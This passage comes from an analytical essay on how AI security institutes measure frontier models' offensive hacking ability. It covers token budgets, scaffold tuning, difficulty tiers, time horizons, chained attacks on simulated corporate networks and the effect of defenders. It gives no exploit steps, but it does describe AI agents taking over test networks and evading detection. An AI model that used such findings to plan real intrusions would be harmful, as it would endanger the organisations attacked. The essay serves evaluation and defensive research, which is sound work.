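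These attempts cost little by the standards of governments or organised criminals. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI paid around $10 for an average attempt and less than $60 for the most expensive. Five attempts at each of 70 tasks would cost about $3,500. Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. At $10 an attempt, a model with a 20% success rate costs $50 per solved task. The cost per success falls at first as the token budget grows, because tiny budgets produce hardly any successes. It rises again once the extra tokens mostly go to attempts that have already gone wrong.

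For someone thinking about attackers, $50 per solved task may be easier to use than 20% or 89%. They can compare it with what a skilled person would charge for the same work, and an attacker can lower it by finding a cheaper model.

AISI now tests leading models at several budgets and treats capability as a curve, with a score for each budget. A single percentage at a tier is one point on that curve, and if the curve is still rising there, the model can score higher with a larger budget.

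### What a better scaffold buys

An attacker can also improve the scaffold, the software around the model. For the Trends Report, AISI spent two weeks improving a leading model's scaffold. Staff changed the command-line tool, rewrote the instructions to cover known attack patterns, and reorganised the agent to handle longer tasks. They then compared the new scaffold with their previous best one at up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

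With an optimised scaffold, the same model scored nearly 10 percentage points higher. It also reached 25% success with only about 13% of the tokens it needed with an unoptimised scaffold, equivalent to halving the token budget about three times. So a group with less money and a good engineer might get the same result from a model as a richer group that uses it off the shelf.

AISI is unclear about which tasks it used to measure the gain. In the text, it calls them its "development set", the tasks on which staff try out changes. In the chart caption, it refers to its cyber task set and says it did the two weeks of tuning on separate tasks. If AISI measured the gain on the same tasks it used for tuning, the gain on new tasks is probably less than 10 points. AISI also tested only one model, and a scaffold that suits one model may not suit another.

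Smaller repairs can also affect scores. While testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, the UK institute found that its Python tool was timing out and that agents weren't reliably getting the name of the target machine. Performance rose when staff fixed both problems. They also counted attempts as correct when the agent had found the flag but formatted it wrongly because of an ambiguous prompt. In the next joint test, the early version of o1 had trouble calling tools in the required format, and the institutes had to add ways for it to recover from errors. They warned that a version better suited to tools might have done better. On technical non-expert tasks, o1 scored 79% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 90%, and these problems may explain some of the gap.

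The standard error does not account for the effects of limited budgets and scaffolds. US AISI and UK AISI noted that their error bars did not reflect how much the results might change with a different agent design. A published score for the upper tiers therefore has a statistical error that could go either way, and a separate error from limited budgets and scaffolds that mostly makes the model look weaker than it is.

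### When models run out of expert tasks

A test is saturated when models score so high on it that their scores no longer distinguish them. By May 2026, AISI's narrow tasks were nearly saturated. AISI had six tasks that it estimated would take a human expert eight hours or more. A newer version of Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with the 2.5-million-token cap. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth once AISI removed the cap.

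These were the longest tasks, not necessarily the expert ones, and AISI didn't say how many were in the expert tier. The 73% from April also left plenty of room for improvement, although it came from an earlier version of Mythos Preview. So the published figures don't prove that the expert tier is saturated. But developers have since released stronger models, including the two GPT-6 models that broke into AISI's well-secured range, and it would be surprising if those left many expert tasks unsolved.

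The expert tier is the highest and has no upper limit. If models have solved nearly all of its tasks, their scores no longer distinguish the strongest models, because a model that could just manage every expert task would get the same 100% as one that could do far harder things.

AISI has kept models' scores distinguishable partly by keeping its small budget of 2.5 million tokens. It explained in May that without this cap, success rates were too high to calculate time horizons, the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability. The cap lowers scores enough to reveal differences between models. However, a model that could solve a task for a few dollars more counts as failing it, so a capped score shows which model gets furthest on a fixed budget but is a poor guide to what an attacker could achieve.

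The token budget seems to affect the order of models less than it affects their percentage scores, which people use to make claims about expert-level attackers. In its July 2026 comparison of open-weight and closed models, AISI matched each open-weight model with closed ones of similar ability, using 70 tasks and the small budget. The matches stayed the same when it used all 96 tasks and 50 million tokens.

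Harder tasks would be a more lasting solution, but they make new scores difficult to compare with old ones, which is why AISI kept to its 70-task subset in July. If it filled the expert tier with harder tasks, a new model might score 40% where an older one had scored 73%, and AISI would have to run the older model again to show that the harder tasks explained the lower score.

Judging by the titles of AISI's posts, the July comparison was the latest tier result it had published by 26 October 2026. The joint AISI and CAISI assessment of Kimi K3, also from July, reported no scores by tier.

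## Whether tasks that are hard for people are hard for models

A reader who concludes that a model can do an apprentice's work because it has completed expert-level tasks is assuming that the tiers form a cumulative scale, also called a Guttman scale. On such a scale, anyone who passes a hard question also passes all the easier ones, so a reader can infer all of a person's results from the hardest question they pass.

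Cumulative scales work fairly well for people because people learn most skills in a similar order. Someone who can take over a browser by corrupting its memory learned to use a command line years earlier. A language model learns from text in no such order, so there is less reason to expect it to have the easier skills whenever it has the harder ones. AISI bases its tiers on judgements about people, and whether the tiers also form a cumulative scale for models depends on how strictly one defines such a scale.

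### Expert successes and apprentice failures

In 2025, the tiers did not strictly rank tasks by how hard they were for models. AISI tested the first model that could complete any expert-level task that year, while the best models still averaged only 50% on apprentice tasks. Under a strict ranking, a model that solved an expert task would have solved every apprentice task too.

That standard is harsh for a system whose results vary between attempts. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of completing a typical apprentice task and a 5% chance of completing a typical expert one. If AISI gave it ten attempts at each of eight expert tasks, it would succeed in about four of the 80 attempts, and AISI could truthfully report that it had completed expert-level tasks. The expert tasks would still be much harder for it than the apprentice ones. AISI also didn't say that the first model to complete an expert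 task was one of those averaging 50%.

A looser scale would fail only if a model reliably solved some expert tasks and reliably failed some apprentice ones. The 50% average doesn't show whether that happened, because a model could average 50% by solving every apprentice task half the time or by solving half of them every time. Newer models do worse than their predecessors on some tasks, which suggests uneven skills, but models got only five attempts per task, so some of those drops are probably due to chance.

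Models' average success falls as tasks get harder for people. In the joint tests of 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 both scored far lower on apprentice tasks than on technical non-expert ones. *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents* (2025) found the same pattern on capture-the-flag tasks in four difficulty bands. Claude 4 Sonnet solved all the very easy tasks and just over 40% of the difficult ones, while weaker models such as GPT-4.1 solved fewer than 10% of the difficult ones.

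Models also tend to solve the hardest tasks last. In Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, leading models scored near zero on the hard tier until mid-2025, then reached roughly 60% within months. According to *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026), the challenges that agents still could not solve in live contests in mid-2026 were of kinds that benchmarks rate among the hardest, including new mathematical cryptography and race conditions, which are flaws that depend on the exact timing of events.

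So the tiers are in the right order of difficulty for models, at least on average. They also seem to work for comparing one model with another. In July 2026, AISI found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex at all four levels, so none of the three was unusually strong on expert tasks for its score on easier ones. But all three could still differ from people in the same way. People's skills are uneven too, and a cryptographer with ten years' experience may fail an apprentice task about websites. To find out whether models are more uneven than people, researchers need results from people and agents on the same tasks.

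### People and agents on the same challenges

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) compared human teams with AI agents at a 24-hour university contest. The researchers wrote 17 new challenges with help from a security firm, so no model could have seen the solutions in its training data. They ran 12 agents alongside the human teams, combining four scaffolds with three Claude models. The best agent came second on the human scoreboard.

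Different challenges were hard for the agents and the human teams. About 92% of the agents solved one logic challenge that only 44% of the teams solved, and 75% of the agents solved a cryptography challenge that 51% of the teams solved. The agents did worse than the human teams at reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. They solved about 17% of those challenges, while the teams solved about 27%.

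The human teams could use an AI assistant, so their results partly reflect what is easy for a model, and unaided people might have differed more from the agents. The agents' average also includes Haiku 3.5, a weak model that solved none of the three reverse engineering challenges with any scaffold. With Sonnet 4.5, the two best scaffolds solved two of them. Reverse engineering was therefore hard for the agents as a group but much less so for the strongest ones, and developers have since released far stronger models.

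One of the reverse engineering failures shows that a task can be hard for an agent for reasons a human grader would never consider. The task was a program that opened a window and revealed the flag when the user typed the right password. The program would have opened easily on an ordinary laptop, but the agent's machine had no display, so the agent spent its whole budget trying to get the program to start. It found the flag after a person told it to study the code without running it, supplied a file that a firewall had blocked, and suggested that it look through more of the program.

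An earlier comparison found nearly the opposite about reverse engineering. *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (2025) compared an agent with human players of similar overall skill from picoCTF's 2024 contest, which had 46 challenges and almost 7,000 participants. The agent did better than those players in cryptography and reverse engineering, and worse on web challenges, many of which required graphical tools that it couldn't use. Both studies found that agents were good at cryptography, where a challenge often consists of reading some code and writing a script. Beyond that, which kinds of task are hard for models seems to depend on the model, the tools and the particular challenges, while AISI's grade for a task stays the same as these change.

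Familiarity probably also affects how hard a task is for a model. Al-Kaswan, Vízner and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, tested agents on realistic challenges and gave partial credit for progress. The agents did best on common types of challenge and worst on those that required them to discover something non-standard or adapt over a long attempt. If a technique takes people years to master but appears in hundreds of published solutions, AISI's graders might label a task "expert" when it is fairly routine for a model. A simple task on an unusual system could be harder for a model than its tier suggests.

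### How closely the two kinds of difficulty agree

AISI has a tier and a success rate for every task it runs, so it could calculate how well the tiers predict the success rates. A common measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares two orderings of the same items. It is 1 if the orderings match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. If tasks' difficulty for people perfectly predicted their difficulty for models, the correlation between human difficulty and model success would be −1.

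In mathematics, *RIDE* (2025) reported a correlation of about −0.52 between human difficulty ratings of problems and the average accuracy of language models. Squaring that gives 0.27, so the human ratings account for roughly a quarter of the variation in how the problems rank for models. If the correlation is similar for hacking, a tier name is a fair guide to a model's average over many tasks but a rather poor guide to whether it can do any particular one. The correlation could well be stronger for AISI's suite, which runs from novice tasks to expert ones, because correlations tend to be stronger when the items cover a wide range of difficulty.

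Researchers can also do without human ratings by using item response methods, like the one in the Kimi K3 assessment. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, used a related method in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) to put about fifteen cyber benchmarks on a single scale. It entered each of AISI's four tiers as a separate benchmark, which could in principle show whether the expert tier is also the hardest for models. However, AISI's larger token budget for the upper two tiers would make those tiers look easier than they are.

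### Human time as a second measure of difficulty

AISI also grades its narrow tasks by how long a human expert would need to complete them. It has timed experts on only some tasks and relies on experts' estimates for the rest. The longest task takes 12 hours, and AISI timed only a few people on the six that take eight hours or more.

Grading tasks by how long they take people has some advantages over sorting them into tiers. Eight hours is twice as long as four, but nobody can say how much harder an expert task is than a practitioner one. Using time also lets AISI summarise a model's results in a single figure, the time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced this measure at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. It defines the 50% time horizon as the time people typically take on tasks that a model completes with a 50%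 success rate.

To find the horizon, testers run the model on tasks of many lengths and fit a curve to its successes and failures. The usual curve is logistic, which means that it falls smoothly from near 100% on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the time an expert needs for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the model's probability of success is one half. Testers choose the h and β that best fit the results, and can then calculate the task length for any success rate.

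AISI focuses on the 80% success rate because a model that fails half the time isn't very reliable. It estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take experts 16 minutes, as long as they resemble those in AISI's suite. An 80% chance of success is odds of 4 to 1. Suppose, for illustration, that β is 1, so that each doubling of task length halves the odds. Sonnet 4.5 would then have odds of 2 to 1 on a 32-minute task, even odds on a 64-minute task and about a 12% chance on an eight-hour task. Its 50% horizon would be 64 minutes, four times its 80% horizon, so a horizon means little without its success rate.

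The formula is an item response model. Such a model normally estimates each task's difficulty from the results, but here the testers set the difficulty equal to the logarithm of human time. They assume that tasks that take people longer are harder for models, although the results can still undermine this assumption. If human time had nothing to do with success, β would be close to zero and the curve would be flat.

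Outside hacking, Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, describes an MIT study of text-based work tasks in which success rates fell surprisingly slowly as tasks got longer. By the third quarter of 2025, leading models succeeded 70% of the time on tasks that take people an hour and 50% of the time on tasks that take a week. Lowering the chosen success rate by 20 percentage points therefore moves the time horizon from an hour to a week, and the time a task takes people is a weak predictor of whether a model will fail it.

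### Doubling times and the end of the suite

In the Trends Report, AISI found that the 50% horizon for cyber tasks rose from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025, with a doubling time of at most roughly eight months. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the 80% horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, when developers began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Over a year, an eight-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by about 2.8, and a 4.7-month doubling time multiplies it by about 5.9.

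AISI fitted this trend to only a few models, but the estimated doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever one was left out. METR's results for software tasks implied a similar doubling time of 4.2 months. Errors in the human times might not affect the trend much. If AISI had overestimated every task's length by a factor of two, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be the same.

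The trend is more vulnerable to errors that affect only the long tasks. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* raises this problem about METR's software tasks. Suppose one task takes people from 1 to 10 hours and another takes from 1 to 100. If only the people who finish fairly quickly are recorded, the two tasks will appear to take about the same time. The second task's recorded length would then be far too short, and a model that solved it would get too little credit. AISI has so few timings for its longest tasks that a couple of unusually fast or slow experts could similarly make the recorded lengths too short or too long.

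Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the trend predicted, but AISI could no longer say by how much. To find a model's horizon, the task length at which its success rate falls to 80%, testers need tasks long enough that the model fails fairly often. These two models almost never failed, even on the six longest tasks. If a model solves every task up to 12 hours long, testers can't tell whether its horizon is 20 hours or 200.

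The size of the jump has to be measured with other tests. Epoch AI's combined scale doesn't use how long tasks take people. On that scale, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from tests on which models could still improve. The jump is therefore unlikely to result from AISI's time estimates.

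### Long tasks and skilled tasks

How long a task takes doesn't determine how much skill it needs. Searching thousands of files for a stray password could take an expert all day, but a patient apprentice could do it just as well, so AISI would give it a long time estimate and a low skill tier. Recognising that an encryption scheme uses a subtly unsafe number might take a specialist only ten minutes, but AISI would put it in a high tier because most other people would never manage it.

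A model may be well suited to both tasks, since it can read files quickly without getting bored and may have seen the unsafe number in its training text. The difference between them matters most to someone who wants to know what kind of human work a model could replace. A model that completed the day-long search would save an attacker a day of cheap labour, and one that completed the encryption task would save them from having to find a specialist, but a time horizon gives far more credit for the search.

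The first expert tasks that models solved may have been short ones that depended on knowledge, since the 50% horizon was only a little over an hour in mid-2025. That may help to explain why the first expert-level successes came so early. AISI has not said how long those tasks take a person, but it could test this explanation by reporting scores by both tier and length.

The horizon also depends on whose time the testers use. In March 2025, AI agents entered a public contest with 8,129 registered human teams. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) found that the agents could solve challenges that took a median participant about an hour. A few months later, Peters (2025), in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, estimated a 50% horizon of six minutes for the best models, based on the time an expert would need. The tasks, models and scaffolds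 differed too, so the choice of person doesn't explain the whole tenfold gap. But an expert is faster than a typical contestant, so the same success gives a shorter horizon when measured in expert time.

### Ten professionals and 291 tasks

Peters acknowledged weaknesses in that estimate in *Extending cyber task horizons* (2025). Each model had only one attempt per task, the human times relied heavily on AI assistance, and all the longer tasks came from capture-the-flag contests. Peters and Jack Payne then extended the work at Lyptus Research, an Australian non-profit, to address these problems.

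The 2026 Lyptus study used 291 tasks, and ten offensive security professionals calibrated its time estimates. It added tests based on real software vulnerabilities and covered models from GPT-2 (2019) to the leading models of early 2026. The best, GPT-5.3 Codex and Opus 4.6, had 50% horizons of 3.1 and 3.2 hours. In the passage Clark quotes, Lyptus reports that the horizon has doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, or every 5.7 months for models released since 2024.

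The faster rate is close to AISI's 4.7 months, even though Lyptus used different tasks, different experts and a 50% success rate. This is good evidence that models are quickly becoming able to do longer cyber tasks, but weaker evidence that human time is the right measure of difficulty for models, because both groups built that measure into their methods.

Both groups also limited the tokens a model could use, which makes long tasks harder for models whether or not they require more skill. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that when Lyptus raised the limit from 2 million tokens to 10 million, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. At the study's faster doubling rate, improvements in the models alone would take about ten months to produce a gain that large. Many of the tasks between three and ten hours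 long had therefore been hard for the model mainly because it ran out of tokens, and an attacker could buy more.

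## Whether solving separate tasks means being able to carry out an attack

An attack on a company's network takes many steps, and most depend on earlier ones. A model can therefore be good at every step and still fail at most attacks. A tier score doesn't show how often this would happen, because AISI runs each narrow task separately.

### The arithmetic of a chain

Suppose an attack has n steps, the model must complete all of them, and it has the same chance p of completing each one. If success at one step has no bearing on success at the next, then:

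chance of completing the attack = p^n

The Last Ones, AISI's simulated corporate network, has 32 steps. A model that completes each step 97% of the time would complete the whole attack 38% of the time. At 90% per step, it would succeed 3% of the time. To have an even chance, it would need to complete each step about 98% of the time.

This formula is too pessimistic. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview averaged 73% on expert tasks. If each of the range's 32 steps had been as hard for it as an expert task, it would have completed the range about once in 24,000 attempts, but AISI recorded three complete runs out of ten. Many of the steps are presumably much easier than an expert task. The formula also doesn't account for an agent's ability to try again.

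Retries greatly increase the chance of completing an attack. A model that gets two independent tries at each step, with a 90% chance of success each time, completes a step 99% of the time and the whole attack 72% of the time, up from 3% with one try per step. With three tries per step, even a model that succeeds at 73% of its tries would complete slightly more than half of its attacks. In practice, though, the tries are rarely independent. For example, a model that fails because it doesn't understand an encryption scheme will probably keep failing when it tries again.

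Alternative routes also help an attacker. If a network has two unrelated routes to the same goal, and the model has a 38% chance of succeeding on each, the model has a 62% chance of getting through on at least one.

Mistakes early in an attack can make the rest of it harder. An agent that crashes a server may lose a route it needs later, and one that misreads the layout of the network may spend most of its budget on a machine that leads nowhere. According to Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, models commonly do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put them in order, follow a branching plan or fix a problem they caused. Irregular concludes that tests of separate tasks underestimate the risk, but they seem to overestimate it, because a model can pass them and still fail at these parts of an attack.

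The steps are also unlikely to be equally hard. If they were, a model that completed The Last Ones in 30% of its runs would have about a 96% chance of completing each step, and its failed runs would end after about 12 steps on average. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps across all ten runs, so its seven failed runs averaged about 18. Seven runs are too few to prove much, but they suggest that the model completed a long series of manageable steps and then reached a hard one. If a few hard steps decide most runs, a model's success depends more on whether it can do those steps at all than on its average reliability.

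### What a network adds to a task

In a typical capture-the-flag task, every machine can reach every other one, and a quick scan reveals the whole layout. A player in a range has to explore the network to learn its layout. Ghanem pointed out that much of this work is extremely boring, which is why people who design contests for human players leave it out. People and models may also differ most here, because a model doesn't get bored but can lose track of what it has found. A document in one part of the network may describe the layout of another part, and the attacker has to remember it and recognize why it matters.

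AISI built its earlier ranges to start after the attacker has got into the network. Ghanem said there are many ways to get that first access, and that AISI was more interested in whether a model could then move through the network and gain more control. Completing one of these ranges therefore doesn't show that a model can choose a target or get past the outer defences.

The Trends Report describes a range with nine flags that together make up one multi-step attack. AISI rated each flag's difficulty by its complexity, using the same names as its tiers, and published results for the first three. The first flag was at technical non-expert level and the next two were at apprentice level. AISI reported that models were getting better at the first flag but still had low success rates on the other two.

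AISI tested each flag in isolation, so chaining can't explain those low rates. The best models at the time were completing about half of the narrow apprentice tasks, so an apprentice flag in a range seems to have been harder than an apprentice task outside one. Each flag required a sequence of actions, which probably accounts for much of the difference. AISI may also have rated flags as easier than equally hard tasks.

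### The first complete attacks

The Last Ones covers a whole attack on a corporate network, from exploring it to taking full control. The network has four separate sections, and AISI allows a model up to 100 million tokens per run. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16 steps on average.

In May 2026, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had solved the range in six of ten runs, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had solved it in three of ten. The rise from three to six is weak evidence of greater capability, because two equally capable models given ten runs each would differ by at least three successes roughly a quarter of the time.

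The better evidence of improvement came from Cooling Tower, a range focused on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The April version of Mythos Preview had failed to complete it, but the newer version succeeded in three of ten runs. Testers had learned little about attacks on industrial equipment from the April failure, because the model got stuck in the range's ordinary IT sections. If a model fails early in a chain, testers learn nothing about how it would have handled the later steps.

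Both ranges were easier targets than many real networks. They had deliberate weaknesses and no defenders, and a model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI therefore said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended network.

### Zero Energy

AISI's next published range, Zero Energy, was meant to be much harder. It simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the American security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review its security design. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the range took five months to design, build and secure.

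In Zero Energy, AISI tried to follow good security practice and left the models to find any weaknesses it had missed. This is the main difference from earlier ranges such as The Last Ones, where a designer had deliberately put each weakness in place and knew that the steps led to the goal.

The network has separate systems for managing accounts in its corporate, management and research sections. Administrators use a dedicated workstation for sensitive work, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and software on the machines looks for malicious activity. The models started from a machine that could connect to the network but had no account on it. Their goal was to gain administrative control of the Windows computers in the research section, and they got no other guidance.

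AISI published the results on 1 December 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra reached the goal in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

| Range | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 3 of 10 |
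| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | None |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to remain unsolved for much longer.

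GPT-6.2 Astra broke into this network in all 12 runs, which is strong evidence that it can do so reliably. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed 12 times in a row only about 5% of the time. The results are weaker evidence about networks in general, because every run was on the same one.

Zorz listed several conditions from AISI's technical report that favoured the models. The models' cyber safeguards were off. The range had automated protection, but no person or AI system responded to signs of an attack. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that helps protect stored credentials, because it didn't work well on the range's virtual machines. The computers also had only the updates available before September 2026, so they were more than two months behind when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

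AISI also misconfigured a router. The models were supposed to break into the outward-facing machines first, but the error let them reach protected internal services as if they were already inside. This makes Zero Energy more like the earlier ranges, where the attacker starts with access. The result still matters, because real networks have badly configured routers too, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed even though it presumably had the same opening.

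Other differences from a real company probably made the attack harder. Zero Energy had no real users who could be deceived or leave a password in the wrong place, and none of the forgotten old systems that accumulate in most organisations. The small network ran entirely on the fictional company's own machines, so the results don't show how the models would do against the cloud services that most organisations now use to manage accounts. AISI added that a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human guiding the agent could improve these results.

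### Where tier scores and range results disagree

Tier scores and range results have broadly improved together. Mythos Preview was both the strongest model on expert tasks and the first to complete The Last Ones. Among the models for which AISI has published both kinds of result, none that did badly on narrow tasks has completed a range. One would expect this if an attack requires all the separate skills and something more. A low tier score is therefore fairly good evidence that a model can't carry out an attack alone, but a high score doesn't establish whether it can.

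High scores on separate tasks can leave open whether a model can carry out an attack. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% on separate network attack tasks and 85% on tasks that involve finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, while GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on both. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, although those scores might suggest it would do so only somewhat less often than GPT-6 Astra.

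A long attack fails if any step fails, which explains part of this. A model that succeeds at 94% of steps completes a 32-step attack only 14% of the time, and one that succeeds at 85% completes it less than 1% of the time. A modest gap between two high scores can therefore mean that one model usually completes long attacks and the other usually fails. But higher reliability is probably not the whole explanation. AISI saw the GPT-6 models form hypotheses, design experiments to test them, and build or repair their own tools, which no model had done in AISI's earlier ranges. Tasks that have a single hidden answer, and that the designer knows are solvable, may require little research of this kind.

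Irregular's assessment also seems to conflict with AISI's on one point. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, while AISI describes Zero Energy as a more secure network that the same model broke into every time. The two organisations tested different systems, and Zero Energy was arguably not fully hardened, because it had a protection turned off and a misconfigured router. Like "expert", "hardened" has no fixed meaning, so readers need to know which defences were working.

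The tier and range results also disagree for the open-weight model GLM-5.2. It matched Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, at all four tiers, but on The Last Ones it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. The disagreement was stronger for DeepSeek's V4-Pro, also open-weight, which was comparable to Opus 4.5 on the narrow tasks but fell below the weaker Sonnet 4.5 on the range. Someone who had seen only the tier results would have overestimated how close both models were to the best closed ones.

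The token budget was 2.5 million per narrow task and 100 million per range run, which might explain why open-weight models fell behind only on the ranges, if they made poorer use of a large budget. However, allowing 50 million tokens on narrow tasks didn't change the matches there, so the budget is unlikely to explain much.

On the range, GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens on average than any other model, kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI says these results alone can't show whether the model lacked a skill the next step required or could no longer keep a long plan together. AISI could test this by starting the model just after the point where it stalls. A model that lacked one skill should then continue normally, while one that had lost track of its plan should also do better at the difficult step if it starts there.

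AISI treats the range comparison as weaker evidence than the tier comparison because it has far fewer ranges than tasks. That is reasonable for ranking models, but for judging whether a model can attack a network, I think the ranges are better evidence than the tasks because they are more relevant.

### Whether "expert" still describes the model

AISI defines an expert task by the experience a person would need, but it describes The Last Ones by the time a person would need, about 20 hours. Going by the published description, every step in the range could suit an apprentice or a practitioner, and the difficulty could be in finding the right order and not giving up. If so, a model that completes the range has shown persistence and organisation, which are useful to an attacker, but not necessarily an expert's knowledge.

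The word fits Zero Energy better. The models drew on network protocol analysis, operating system internals and cryptography to get through it, and they devised new techniques when existing ones didn't work. Many people with ten years in security could not do all of that. AISI said the results support OpenAI's view that both GPT-6 models have reached the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability.

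In some ways "expert" now understates what GPT-6.2 Astra offers, because an attacker with enough money could run several copies of it at once, and a human expert can't be copied. AISI must have run several copies itself when it tested the model from 10 to 13 November, since 12 runs with a median of 15.4 hours can't fit into four days one after another.

The word is still too strong in other ways. AISI chose the target and the goal, and a run ended when the model obtained one administrator's credential. A human expert running a real operation also has to decide which data to take, get it out, and perhaps keep access for months undetected. According to Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+*, a full operation can take an expert weeks or months. Irregular also says that models can now chain tasks into full operations, and cites a recent intrusion that a swarm of AI agents sustained for several days.

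Describing the target would be more useful than describing a person's skill level. A company director who reads that a model "can take over a small, fairly secure network when nobody responds" can see which of their own defences the test left out.

### What live defenders would add

The most important missing defence is people who notice an attack and respond. In 2025, Ghanem said the first thing to check in a realistic test was probably whether a model could avoid detection. AISI has since added automated protection to a range, but in Zero Energy nobody acted on what that protection found.

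Retries make long attacks feasible in an undefended range, but with live defenders every action, including each retry, would risk detection. If defenders had a 2% chance of noticing and stopping each action, an attacker who needed 32 actions would finish undetected about 52% of the time. An attacker who needed three tries at every step would take 96 actions and finish undetected only 14% of the time.

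Models' ability to stay hidden also seems to lag behind their other skills. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on Irregular's evasion tasks, barely above GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%, although it scored 100% in two other categories. So although OpenAI's models went from never succeeding on Zero Energy to succeeding every time, that improvement may not carry over to a network with an alert security team. However, the models AISI tested had no reason to avoid detection, and they might behave differently if a test penalised them for setting off alarms.

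Speed also matters, because a security team would have had about 15 hours to interrupt GPT-6.2 Astra's median run but only about five for its fastest. A team that works office hours could miss an entire attack that began in the evening.

Automated defenders could respond faster. According to Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense*, AI attackers' success rate fell to between 0% and 55% when an automated defender closed off connections and changed the network's rules during the attack. The company develops tools of this kind, so it has an interest in the result. The range is also wide, and at the upper end the attacker still succeeded more often than not.

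Human defenders vary just as much. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) describes how staff at CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, attacked two organisations in authorised tests and gained high-level control of both networks. One organisation's security team detected and contained the initial break-in, while the other's detected nothing.

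This makes it hard to score models on a defended range. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, argue that tests now need active defenders because passive targets are becoming too easy for models. They also warn that such tests are much more complex and expensive to build, and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. The same model might fail against the first of CISA's two organisations and succeed against the second, so AISI would have to grade the defenders as well as the tasks.

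## How attackers are ranked and what they need besides skill

A company director who fears that any criminal can now get expert hacking help assumes that criminals lacked expertise before. AISI's tiers can't show whether that is true, because they grade tasks by skill alone. Other organisations' scales for ranking attackers or attacks include other factors as well as skill.

### Three classes of attacker

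In January 2024, the NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* divided attackers into three classes and forecast how much AI would help each of them over two years. It defined the classes by intent, skill and resources together:

- Highly capable states have high intent, are highly skilled in both AI and hacking, and have ample resources.
- Capable states, companies that sell to states, and organised crime groups also have high intent. They are skilled but have some limits on resources.
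- Less-skilled hackers for hire, opportunistic criminals and hacktivists (people who hack for a political cause) have novice skills, few resources and opportunistic intent.

The NCSC then rated the uplift it expected at each stage of an attack. On its scale, plain "uplift" is more than "moderate uplift" but less than "significant uplift".

| Stage | Highly capable states | Capable states, sellers to states, organised crime | Less-skilled attackers |
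|---|---|---|---|
| Researching the target | Moderate uplift | Moderate uplift | Uplift |
| Deceiving people, stealing passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant uplift, from a low base |
| Making malware and exploits | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal uplift | Moderate uplift, from a low base |
| Moving between machines in a network | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift | No uplift |
| Getting data out | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

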